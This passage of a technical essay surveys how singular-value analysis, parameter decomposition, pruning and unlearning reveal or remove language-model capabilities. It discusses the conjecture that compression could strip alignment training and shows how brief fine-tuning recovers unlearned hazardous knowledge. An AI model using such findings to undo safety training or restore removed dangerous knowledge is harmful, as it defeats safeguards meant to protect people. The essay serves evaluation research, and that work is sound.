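A matrix can also hold more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a separate axis. The matrix has one singular value of 1.41 for the axis and two of 1.22 for the plane. The largest singular value therefore comes from heads and tails together, and no singular direction corresponds to rock alone. Ivanov and colleagues add that two models can have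 similar heavy-tailed spectra even though their features share directions in very different ways.

### Learning the components instead

Parameter decomposition is meant to find the maps themselves. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed splitting a network's parameters into components that add up to the original network, with each component as simple as possible and as few as possible necessary for any one input. Every component was as large as the whole network, and the user had to choose in advance how many to use for each input.

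Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the idea cheaper by splitting each matrix into one-direction maps:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^T.$$

This resembles a singular value decomposition, but the vectors needn't be perpendicular and there can be more maps than dimensions. For each map, a small auxiliary network predicts an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for the input $x$. Training then multiplies the map by a random factor

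$$m_c = g_c(x) + (1-g_c(x))\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}.$$

A map with importance 1 stays intact, and a map with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. The method adjusts the maps and the predicted importances together to minimise a weighted sum of these losses:

- **Faithfulness:** the mean squared difference between $W$ and $\sum_c u_c v_c^T$.
- **Reconstruction:** the difference between the original network's output and the output with the random factors. A second version applies the factors to one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy.
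- **Minimality:** $\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$ with $p > 0$, which pushes the importances towards zero.

The 60-degree example shows why these losses can be lower for the original maps. Suppose the next layer subtracts 0.5 from each output and sets negative results to zero. The code input then gives (0.5, 0), even if we remove any fraction of the French map. Each of the two inputs therefore depends on only one map. If we use singular directions instead, removing the larger gives (0, 0) and removing the smaller gives (0.25, 0.25), so both inputs depend on both directions and the minimality loss is about twice as high.

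Without that threshold, the French map would add 0.5 to the second output on code, and the method would count the map as important there. What counts as a separate mechanism therefore depends on later layers, which a singular value decomposition of one matrix does not include.

The random factors also prevent training from splitting one map into many narrow copies, each switched on only for the few inputs it handles. With random factors, the copies for other inputs are partly on as well, and together they spoil the output.

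### From toy networks to a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy networks, some with a known answer. One network compresses 5 features into 2 dimensions and another compresses 40 into 10. In both, the learned maps pointed almost exactly in the correct directions, and their average lengths were within about 1% of the true ones. The earlier method shrank the maps by about 10%. For the smaller network, the method used only 5 of the 20 available maps.

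The correct answer is less certain for a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. The earlier method split the network's output matrix into about 100 components, one per function. The newer method produced a single component covering all 50 dimensions, and Bushnaq and colleagues consider the earlier result a mistake caused by a badly chosen setting. They had been unsure beforehand which answer was right, so even toy networks don't always provide an independent check.

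*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a revised method to decompose the 24 attention and feed-forward matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the largest model in these studies. Besides using random factors, the method searches for the factors that do the most damage while still leaving important maps intact. Another new loss penalises maps that are often important, to discourage a map from combining unrelated functions. The losses for faithfulness, minimality and random ablation remain similar.

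The result uses about 10,000 maps, of which an average token needs 205. The number in use stayed about the same when up to four times as many maps were available as in the main run. Many maps have a recognisable role, such as responding to opening brackets. Most query and key maps spread over several attention heads, so ablating a whole head would remove parts of many maps at once.

Deleting individual maps can have specific effects. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 54.7%. Deleting one map lowered this to 15.8%, deleting another to 24.3%, and deleting both to 4.6%. The model then favoured other closing symbols, so it apparently still detected that something was open, but not which bracket.

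### How complete the decomposition is

Keeping only the maps with non-zero importance raises the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, and its perplexity from 15.0 to 18.9. The original model reached that loss after about 12% of its training, so the small set of important maps leaves out much of what the model learned.

A search for damaging ablations is a much harder test. The KL divergence between the model's output distribution and the original, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.83 with 20 search steps and 25.3 with 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but say this decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" at 160 steps. So an importance of zero doesn't show that the model never needs a map on that input.

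The same problem affects explanations of single predictions. On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6% after "lost". When the researchers delete all but six maps, the probability rises to 89.5%, so the six maps are sufficient in the sense of the previous section. But they don't suppress the competing predictions that other maps can produce. When the researchers leave in whatever amount of each other map most harms the prediction, the probability falls below 0.05%. A version of the explanation trained to resist such choices needed 150 maps.

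A participant in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also expects the method to have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that the model uses on every token. The minimality loss can't distinguish them, because all of them are always necessary. This happened in the output matrix of the toy network with 50 neurons. Its 50 maps were active together, and their individual directions were arbitrary, just as singular vectors are when their singular values are equal.

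The method also doesn't identify the capability each map supports. People or automated labellers still have to examine the texts on which a map matters, and Bushnaq and colleagues found cases where the automated labels didn't capture what a map does. To remove coding ability, we would still compare each map's importance on code and on general text, as selective pruning does with neurons. Maps would be better suited to this because they are less likely than neurons to mix several functions. The researchers edited the model's predictions of emotions by hand, but they describe this as a proof of concept, and Llama 3 8B has about 120 times as many parameters as that model.

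An alternative is to train a model whose individual weights are easier to understand, such as a weight-sparse transformer, in which most weights are fixed at zero and each neuron therefore has few connections. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found a single short description of a weight's function for only 12% to 31% of weights. An auditor can't use this approach on an existing model with dense weights.

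## When the inputs change

To find the parameters behind one capability, we have to choose some texts that represent it and others that represent everything else, and a different choice can give different parameters. Ablation results depend on the inputs too, because importance is the average rise in loss over some distribution of inputs $D$. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the tokens in $D$ are French and the rest are English. The importance of a part is then

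$$I_D = (1-p)\,I_{\text{English}} + p\,I_{\text{French}}.$$

If ablating part of a network raises the loss by 0.001 nats per token on English and 1 nat per token on French, that part's importance is 0.011 nats when 1% of the text is French and 0.50 nats, about 45 times as much, when half of it is.

The sign of an ablation's effect can also change with the inputs. In the one-block model of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, removing a single virtual weight typically raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others. Even for weights that clearly help on average, the change in loss over a batch of 16,384 tokens could be positive or negative, so the researchers used a billion tokens to estimate the averages.

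A small change in the inputs can turn a harmful weight into a helpful one. In the invented example based on "IN" and "utions", a connection of strength 3 to a token that is never correct had a helpfulness of −0.00095. When that token is correct, the connection lowers the loss by about 3 nats, so it would help on average if the token were correct once in 3,000 times.

### A behaviour that is rare in the test data

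Suppose a part matters on only one token in 100,000, perhaps in an uncommon programming language. Removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 2 nats, which would cut the probability of the correct token from 80% to 11%, and leaves the average loss on all other tokens unchanged. The overall average loss rises by 2/100,000 = 0.00002 nats, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to 10.0002.

To detect such a small rise, we have to separate it from the random ups and downs that the ablation causes on other tokens. If the loss difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 nats per token, its average over $N$ independent tokens has a standard error of $0.05/\sqrt N$. For the rise to equal two standard errors, we need

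$$N = \left(\frac{2\times 0.05}{0.00002}\right)^2 = 25\text{ million tokens}.$$

Even then, about half of all tests would miss the effect, because the estimate falls below the true value as often as above it. The number of tokens needed also grows with the square of the behaviour's rarity, so a behaviour that occurs on one token in a million would need 2.5 billion tokens.

We need much more compute if we don't know which part to test. Testing each of the roughly 721,000 singular directions in Llama 3 8B on 25 million tokens would take 18 trillion token evaluations. Even if none of the directions mattered, about 16,000 would pass the two-standard-error threshold by chance.

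Looking at the largest rises in loss on single tokens, instead of the average, can help. A rise of 2 nats is 40 times the standard deviation, and a sample of 300,000 tokens has a 95% chance of containing at least one token where it occurs. But this works only if the ablation rarely causes such large rises for other reasons.

Targeted inputs remove the difficulty. On text where the part matters for every token, we could detect a rise of 2 nats from a handful of tokens. But to choose that text, we must already know what the part might do, and people looking for hidden abilities usually don't know that.

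### What pruned image classifiers lost

Pruning researchers encountered this problem before large language models became common. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) compared 30 unpruned ImageNet classifiers with 30 pruned ones at each of several levels of pruning. They removed the smallest weights gradually during training so the remaining weights could adapt.

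Removing 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the most common answer changed on 5,136 test images, about 10% of the total. In 637 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average.

Not all of these changes are damage from pruning. Merely storing the weights at half precision left accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.65%, but changed the most common answer on 2,019 images. The networks were probably already close to undecided on many of the affected images. A changed answer is also not always worse, because people who looked at a sample judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of the others.

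The results on corrupted images are easier to interpret. The 90% pruned networks were 40% less accurate than the unpruned networks on images with shot noise (a kind of graininess), but only 8% less accurate on images with changed brightness.

Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021), in *Lost in Pruning*, asked how many weights we can safely remove if the inputs may change. They defined a network's *prune potential* as the largest share of weights we can remove while keeping its accuracy within 0.5 percentage points of the original on a given distribution of inputs. They repeatedly deleted the smallest weights and retrained the network on ordinary images, then tested it on ordinary and corrupted images. The last column of the table is derived from the other two.

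| Network | Prune potential, ordinary images | Prune potential, corrupted images | Share of weights needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (CIFAR-10) | 84.9% | 66.7% | 15.1% → 33.3% |
| VGG16 (CIFAR-10) | 98.0% | 80.9% | 2.0% → 19.1% |
| WRN16-8 (CIFAR-10) | 98.0% | 95.7% | 2.0% → 4.3% |
| ResNet18 (ImageNet) | 85.8% | 63.6% | 14.2% → 36.4% |

VGG16 and WRN16-8 seem equally redundant on ordinary images, but VGG16 needs almost ten times as many weights on corrupted ones. The figures for corrupted images are averages over many kinds of corruption. For some kinds of noise, ResNet20's prune potential was close to zero, so almost any pruning lowered its accuracy.

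Including some corruptions in the training data recovered much of the loss, even on corruptions that were left out. But those left out belonged to the same four broad types as the ones in training (noise, blur, weather and digital effects). Liebenwein and colleagues suspect that a very different change would do more harm, and they advise against pruning at all if the inputs might change unexpectedly.

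### Calibration data in language models

Most current methods for pruning language models run a small sample of text, the calibration set, through the model to decide which weights are unimportant. In *GPrune-LLM*, Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026) measured how much the importance ranking of feed-forward neurons depends on this text. Rankings from two samples of the same collection had a typical correlation of 0.98, but the correlation fell to 0.62 between Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. Some neurons kept almost the same rank, while others moved a long way.

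Suppose we delete the lower-scoring half of the neurons and the two sets of scores are jointly normal. Roughly, a new sample of the same kind of text would then change about 6% of our choices, and the other kind of text would change about 28%. More text of the same kind can reduce only the first error, which may be why *NIRVANA* (2025) found that larger calibration sets did not consistently improve pruning and sometimes made it worse.

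The consequences can be severe for a single capability. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) deleted 60% of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B using calibration sets of 128 text sequences. The table gives each score as a percentage of the intact model's. In every row but the first, they used SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deletions.

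| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (delete the smallest weights) | 14.5 | 20.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| C4 (web pages) | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| MetaMath (maths problems) | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Mixture with extra code | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 |
| Equal mixture of all four | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

With web pages as the calibration text, the pruned model keeps most of its commonsense score but almost none of its coding ability. Someone who tested only commonsense would conclude that the choice of text hardly matters. The commonsense score also has less room to fall, because it comes from two multiple-choice tests on which guessing would keep about 46% of the intact model's score. (The 20.4 in the first row is far below that, so it may be an error.)

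SparseGPT uses the calibration text both to choose which weights to delete and to adjust the ones that remain, so these results don't isolate the effect of the choice. Wanda scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input, and doesn't adjust the remaining weights. With Wanda, the Llama model kept 1.3% of its coding score when calibrated on web pages and 14.7% when calibrated on the mixture with extra code. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 8.7% and 47.4%. The choice of weights alone can therefore matter a great deal, though how much depends on the model.

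The choice of inputs matters less when pruning removes fewer weights. When SparseGPT removed 30% of the weights, Llama's average over the four columns was 93.3 with web pages and 97.9 with the equal mixture. At 60%, the averages were 40.0 and 58.8. *GRASPrune* (2026) reports a smaller effect in LLaMA-2-7B, where average accuracy stayed between 59.4% and 62.1% across different texts used to choose which structures to remove.

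We can't yet say which tasks avoid this effect. *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025) lists ARC-Easy among the tests most sensitive to calibration text, but ARC-Easy makes up half of the commonsense score that barely changed in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Deletion also lowers scores on some tasks more than others, as it did for HellaSwag and MMLU in the spectral experiments. According to *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025), question-answering performance in two small models fell almost to chance soon after 20% of each model was removed, while reasoning performance declined gradually.

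Changing the form of a question can reveal an ability lost to pruning. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes pruned models that still pick the right answer from a list but can't produce it without the list. It also cites earlier work in which the language of the calibration text affected which languages models could still handle after pruning.

Attention heads that are redundant on one test can matter for other tasks. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes removing 642 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads after identifying them as redundant on LAMBADA. Removing randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy on that test to 20%, whereas removing the redundant ones left it at about 61%. But the model then reproduced far fewer of the passages it had memorised from its training data. This doesn't show that the heads specialise in memory, because small losses per token add up over a long passage, as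 they do over the steps of a maths problem.

### Do circuits carry over to other inputs?

The same question applies to circuits, the small sets of connections that are supposed to be enough to produce a behaviour. Researchers find a circuit on one set of prompts but may want to use it to explain the model's behaviour on others.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this on four tasks, using variants of each task that differed in syntax, complexity or subject matter. For each variant, they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer the circuit preserved on other variants. This measure is called *faithfulness* (1 for all of the preference, 0 for none).

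The circuits carried over in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7, so 172 of 272 attempts succeeded. Some of the failures may be small, because the researchers counted any shortfall larger than sampling noise, but others are large. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in a given box. Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts, but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

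Using more varied prompts doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the resulting circuit may combine several separate mechanisms. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for arithmetic scored −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task, but 98% of its connections were in at least one of the single-task circuits. High faithfulness on varied inputs is therefore not evidence that the model handles them all the same way.

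Conversely, two circuits that contain different connections may still work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested five Pythia models on continuing a random sequence of words that had already appeared in the prompt. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. The 75 circuits they found differed in structure, but so did circuits from repeated runs with equally common words.

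The differences between circuits had no reliable effect when each circuit was tested on the other groups of words. In the models larger than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The tests could have missed an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. But the same procedure found a difference in small networks that used two different rules, so it can detect separate mechanisms.

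The two studies are compatible because they changed different things. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the steps of a copying task the same, while asking about the eighth object instead of the first may require the model to find it differently. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports both outcomes for a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. When the researchers used the circuit to change the model's choice of verb form, they achieved 82% of the intended shift for new subjects and 85% for new verbs. But the circuit no longer applied when they added an adverb after a distracting noun.

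### Outliers chosen from the weights alone

When researchers choose outliers from the weights alone, no calibration text can bias the choice. The weights still depend on the training data, but a fixed threshold gives the same list of outliers whatever the test text. Researchers can also settle the list before running any test, which prevents them from fitting it to a benchmark.

Choosing weights without input data doesn't make the resulting list a better guide to which weights matter. Deleting the smallest weights of Llama 3.1 8B required no calibration text, but it harmed general ability more than any of the calibrated methods in the table. Liebenwein and colleagues also chose weights by size alone, and the share they could safely remove still fell when the images changed.

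Checking the outliers by ablation makes the result depend on data again. Deleting singular direction $i$ changes a layer's output by an average squared amount of $s_i^2$ times the average of $(v_i\cdot x)^2$, which depends on the inputs. Suppose an outlier has a singular value of 10, and its average $(v_i\cdot x)^2$ is 0.0001 on English text and 1 on French. Deleting it causes an average squared change of 0.01 on English and 100 on French. If another direction has a singular value of 2 and an average of 1 in both languages, deleting it causes a change of 4 in each. The outlier therefore looks far less important than the weaker direction on English text, but far more important on French.

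We should therefore ablate the same outliers, measure the damage on many kinds of text, and report each kind separately. Staats and colleagues tested Pythia only on books, but its training data also included code, so its tests should include code too.

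## When the model is fine-tuned

Before releasing a language model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, so that it follows instructions, does one task well or refuses dangerous requests. Anyone who can download the weights can fine-tune the model again. An ablation result describes one set of weights, so fine-tuning can make it out of date. A direction that hardly mattered may become important, and an ability that researchers deleted may return.

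### Small singular values before and after fine-tuning

Staats and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning changes which singular values matter. They used BERT and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. As in their Pythia experiment, they split the singular values of each matrix into tenths, but this time they removed a tenth from all matrices at once (except the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors). They did this in two orders:

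- Remove the tenth, then fine-tune the damaged model on BoolQ.
- Fine-tune the intact model on BoolQ, then remove the tenth.

Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the variation between five training runs, but removing it afterwards made accuracy fall sharply. Removing the largest tenth did serious damage in either order.

They use this result to reconcile two earlier findings. LASER improved some scores by deleting small singular values, while Hsu and colleagues found small singular values essential. Hsu's group fine-tuned their models before deleting anything, whereas the LASER tests involved no further fine-tuning. Both findings make sense if models store much of what they learn during fine-tuning in directions with small singular values.

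But a model can adapt to the loss during fine-tuning only if the directions are removed first. The small directions may therefore have mattered all along, with fine-tuning repairing the damage. The Pythia results suggest this, because the smallest tenth already mattered in that model's up and down projections without any fine-tuning. The BERT experiment supports the more modest conclusion that fine-tuning can make up for the loss of the smallest tenth but not the largest. A third condition, in which the model is fine-tuned, loses the smallest tenth and is then briefly fine-tuned again, would help to separate the two explanations. If accuracy recovered at once, repair would explain most of the difference.

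Alignment training is fine-tuning that makes a model helpful and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Staats and colleagues suggest that alignment may also rely on small singular values, so dropping those values to compress the model could undo the alignment. This is a conjecture, since they tested only fine-tuning on BoolQ. One could test it by deleting small singular values from a chat model and counting how often the model still refuses harmful requests.

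### New directions from low-rank updates

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A cheaper and very common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so the correction contains at most $r$ singular directions. The $\alpha$ in this formula is a scaling factor, not the tail exponent. With $r = 8$, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for each query matrix of Llama 3 8B instead of 16.8 million.

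Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after both kinds of fine-tuning. They found that LoRA adds *intruder dimensions*. An intruder dimension is a singular vector $y_j$ of the fine-tuned matrix that is unlike every original singular vector $x_i$:

$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold the researcher picks. It may seem odd that a vector can differ from all the original ones, since together they span the whole space. But a vector that mixes 4,096 perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them.

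In LLaMA-2-7B fine-tuned on code or maths, LoRA with ranks up to 256 put intruders among the ten largest singular values. Full fine-tuning produced almost none there, as did LoRA with a rank of 2,048 on maths, which suggests that intruders come from concentrating an update in few directions. If two updates have the same energy, but one is spread evenly over 8 directions and the other over 4,096, each direction of the first is $\sqrt{4096/8} \approx 23$ times as strong as each direction of the second. The first update can therefore introduce directions stronger than much of the existing spectrum, while the second only slightly changes existing directions. Real updates from full fine-tuning aren't spread this evenly, so the actual contrast is smaller.

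An intruder is clearly a product of training, so by the reasoning behind outlier searches, it should be important. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this by multiplying the singular value of the largest intruder in each matrix by a factor $\lambda$ below 1. In one LLaMA-2-7B model fine-tuned on maths, $\lambda = 0.3$ lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1% and undid a third of the model's *forgetting*, the rise in loss on ordinary text from fine-tuning. In a RoBERTa model, $\lambda = 0.7$ also undid a third of the forgetting, without lowering accuracy.

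As a control, the experimenters weakened original directions with singular values similar to the intruders', and forgetting got worse. This control is better than most in the deletion experiments because it matches the size of the directions as well as their number. The result shows that two directions of similar size in the same matrix can have opposite effects on ordinary text.

It also shows that some forgetting is reversible. Weakening one direction per matrix restored part of the lost performance without retraining, so fine-tuning had suppressed that part rather than erased it.

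Shuttleworth and colleagues propose choosing between equally accurate fine-tuned models by counting intruders, which requires the base model's weights but no data. The count's rank correlation with forgetting was 0.97 across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates and 0.59 in LLaMA-2-7B. The intruder count and forgetting both grow during training, so the scaling experiment is stronger evidence than either correlation.

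The number of intruders doesn't always predict which fine-tuning method causes more forgetting. Full fine-tuning creates almost none, yet after a single task it usually caused more forgetting than LoRA. But when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, each task added new intruders to the LoRA models, which lost their earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned model did.

### What remains of the base model

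Fine-tuning changes the overall shape of a spectrum much less than it can change individual directions. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026) use this stability to trace which base model a fine-tuned model came from. They compute the tail exponent of every attention and feed-forward matrix from the upper half of its eigenvalues. For LLaMA-2-7B, that gives 224 exponents, one for each of seven matrix types in each of 32 blocks. To compare two models, they calculate the rank correlation of the exponents across blocks for each matrix type and average the seven results.

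Six fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-7B scored between 0.97 and 0.99 against the base model. Six models from other base models scored between 0.60 and 0.92, with the original LLaMA-7B highest. The method identified the right base model for 126 of 128 models derived from eight base models.

This is useful for tracing a model's origin, but it reveals little about whether the model still depends on the same parameters. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise with the same spread as the weights, which doubles the energy of a matrix, similarity was still about 0.98. An intruder would barely change the measure either. Suppose 2,048 eigenvalues lie above the cut-off and the tail exponent is 2.85. The formula for the exponent then implies that the logarithms of their ratios to the cut-off add up to about 1,107. An intruder with an eigenvalue 100 times the cut-off adds 4.6 to that sum and lowers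 the exponent only to 2.84.

To find out whether the outliers still matter, we have to ablate them again in the fine-tuned model. Shihab and colleagues did this for two models, deleting the top 1% of query and key directions in selected layers as before. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.1% to 55.6%, compared with 77.8% after deleting random directions as a control. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct lost 20.9 points on GSM8K and 19.8 on MATH-500, another set of maths problems, compared with 1.2 and 1.5 points for the control.

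The drop of 23.5 points in the Llama model is close to the 25.1 points that its base model lost. We can't easily say whether fine-tuning made the model more or less dependent on these directions, because the answer changes with the measure:

| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 57.8% → 32.7% | 79.1% → 55.6% |
| Share of accuracy kept | 57% | 70% |
| Errors per step, if a problem takes ten steps | 5.3% → 10.6% | 2.3% → 5.7% |

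The instruct model keeps a larger share of its accuracy, but its error rate per step rises about 2.5-fold, while the base model's doubles.

These results show that the strongest directions in the fine-tuned models matter, but not that they are the same directions as in the base model. Full fine-tuning changes the largest singular vectors only slightly, which suggests that many are. Deleting the base model's strongest directions from the fine-tuned model would test this directly. Shihab and colleagues don't extend their claim beyond the two models they tested to other kinds of fine-tuning or to much larger models.

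### Important weights and trainable weights

If a model depends heavily on a few weights, training only those might be an efficient way to fine-tune it. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on OLMo-1B by freezing all other weights and training on the 2,251 training questions of ARC-Easy, a benchmark on which guessing scores about 25%.

| What they trained | Numbers trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
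| Nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| "Super weights" | 100 | 25.30% |
| "Super weights" | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| "Super weights" and their neighbours | about 36,864 | 25.59% |
| Random weights in the down projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| LoRA on the attention matrices | 2.1 million (0.16%) | 66.88% |
| LoRA on the down projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

The term is in quotation marks because most of these weights probably aren't super weights. Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B. The paper gives two accounts of how it chose the rest. Its methods section says the researchers ranked weights by size, while its limitations section says they used the coordinates from the activation search.

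The gains at the bottom of the table are also less certain than they look. Across ten seeds, LoRA on the attention matrices averaged 62.9%, only about 2 points above the untrained model. For OLMo-7B, one table reports 77.3% with LoRA, but another reports a three-seed average of 65.07%, which is below the starting accuracy of 73.3%. The control with random weights used a single seed, but it beat the selected weights by 38 points, which is unlikely to be chance.

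The collapse may simply have happened because the steps were too large. With the Adam family of optimizers, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate or less, whatever its input. About 420 updates at a learning rate of 0.0001 can therefore move a weight by about 0.04. That changes the output by 0.004 if the weight's typical input is 0.1, but by 20 if the input is 500, as it might be for a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to a lack of coordination, because each selected weight changes while the rest of its row and column stay frozen. But the same is true of the randomly chosen weights, and training those did no harm.

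All the training runs used the same learning rate. A much lower one might have prevented the collapse, so the experiment doesn't show that these weights are untrainable.

When LoRA is applied to the attention matrices, the down projections, including their super weights, stay unchanged, and the model can still learn the task. So the weights a model depends on most don't have to change when it learns something new. LoRA's corrections don't seem to have any critical positions. Freezing the 1,000 positions where the correction was largest gave an average accuracy of 62.77%, compared with 62.72% without freezing.

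Important singular directions may be more useful for training than important single weights. Shihab and colleagues started LoRA from the strongest singular directions of each matrix, with extra weight on the very strongest, and subtracted this initial contribution from the frozen part so that the model started unchanged. Their method reached a preset target on GSM8K after 540 updates, compared with 920 for standard LoRA and 680 for PiSSA, an existing method that also starts from the strongest directions.

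Final scores were not clearly better than PiSSA's, so the benefit is speed. Standard LoRA starts with a correction of zero, which may slow it down whichever directions it uses. A fairer comparison would start LoRA from random directions of the same strength.

### Abilities that return after pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots pruned the neurons a model used for code but didn't check whether retraining would restore the ability. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran this kind of check on a simpler ability. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a 66-million-parameter version of BERT, to find and classify names in text. They ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to location names and to other words, and zeroed the top half.

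The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect answers, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. It rose to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight.

This recovery is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems. The original fine-tuning took only three passes, so two more may simply have taught the model the task again. To tell the difference, we would need to know how fast an equally damaged model learns the task for the first time.

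The deletion wasn't very selective either. In DistilGPT2, another small model, Lo and colleagues found that deleting a random half of the neurons did more damage than deleting the half they had chosen for location names. The randomly damaged model also recovered, though more slowly. Its F1 score fell from 0.443 to 0.219, rose to 0.330 after two passes, and exceeded its original level after eight.

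After retraining, earlier layers represented the deleted concept more strongly than before, and the neurons that came to represent it had often already responded to similar concepts. A list of important neurons from the original model would miss some of the important ones in the retrained model, so anyone monitoring for the return of a deleted ability has to search the whole network again.

### Relearning tests

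A relearning test fine-tunes a model briefly to see how quickly a removed capability comes back. This is meant to distinguish knowledge that is gone from knowledge the model still has but can no longer express. Suppose a network computes its answers as $g \cdot f(x)$, where $f$ stores a thousand facts and $g$ is a single number. Setting $g$ to zero removes all the answers. Fine-tuning on ten of the facts could push $g$ back towards 1, which would restore the other 990 too. If we had deleted $f$ instead, fine-tuning on ten facts would restore only those ten.

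Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built their test on this difference. They studied *unlearning*, which means training a model so that it no longer gives certain information. The test has four steps:

1. Collect facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
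3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

If the held-out facts return, the weights must still have contained them. Simpler relearning tests train on the removed facts themselves and count the steps until those facts return, so it is hard to tell whether training uncovered the facts or taught them again. A method that only slows fine-tuning can also do well on these tests.

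Deeb and Roger mostly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The topics were historical dates, general exam questions and hazardous knowledge. They tried three unlearning methods: raising the loss on the unwanted facts, disrupting the model's internal activations on the unwanted topic, and training the model on wrong answers. They set the unlearning strength so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. They unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so that the test would detect more than a failure to recall the facts in one format.

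For all three methods, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on information from pretraining. The exact measure is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

Retraining the original model too is a good control, because practice with the question format then helps both models. But the ratio of their scores doesn't account for guessing. Suppose the original scores 70% on four-option questions and the unlearned model recovers to 61.6%. That is a recovery of 88%, but a model that had lost everything would still show a recovery of 36%. Measured from the 25% that guessing gives, the unlearned model has regained 81%. Even with this correction, most of the information was still in the weights.

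Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned models on made-up names with random years of birth and then applied unlearning. The results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on facts from recent fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining. This casts some doubt on benchmarks with invented facts, such as TOFU, which Datta and colleagues used to show that their importance score helps a model forget. A method that does well on such a benchmark could still leave pretrained knowledge in place.

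Researchers could use the same procedure to test the deletion of neurons or singular directions. For example, they could delete the directions they had selected for a body of knowledge, retrain the model on part of that knowledge and test it on the rest. High recovery would show that the deletion had mostly cut off access to the knowledge. Low recovery is harder to interpret, because a different way of retraining might still recover it.

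### More durable removal

Deeb and Roger define complete removal with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0.$$

For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training data gave that date, the unlearned weights should be the same, apart from the randomness of training. This definition only works for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

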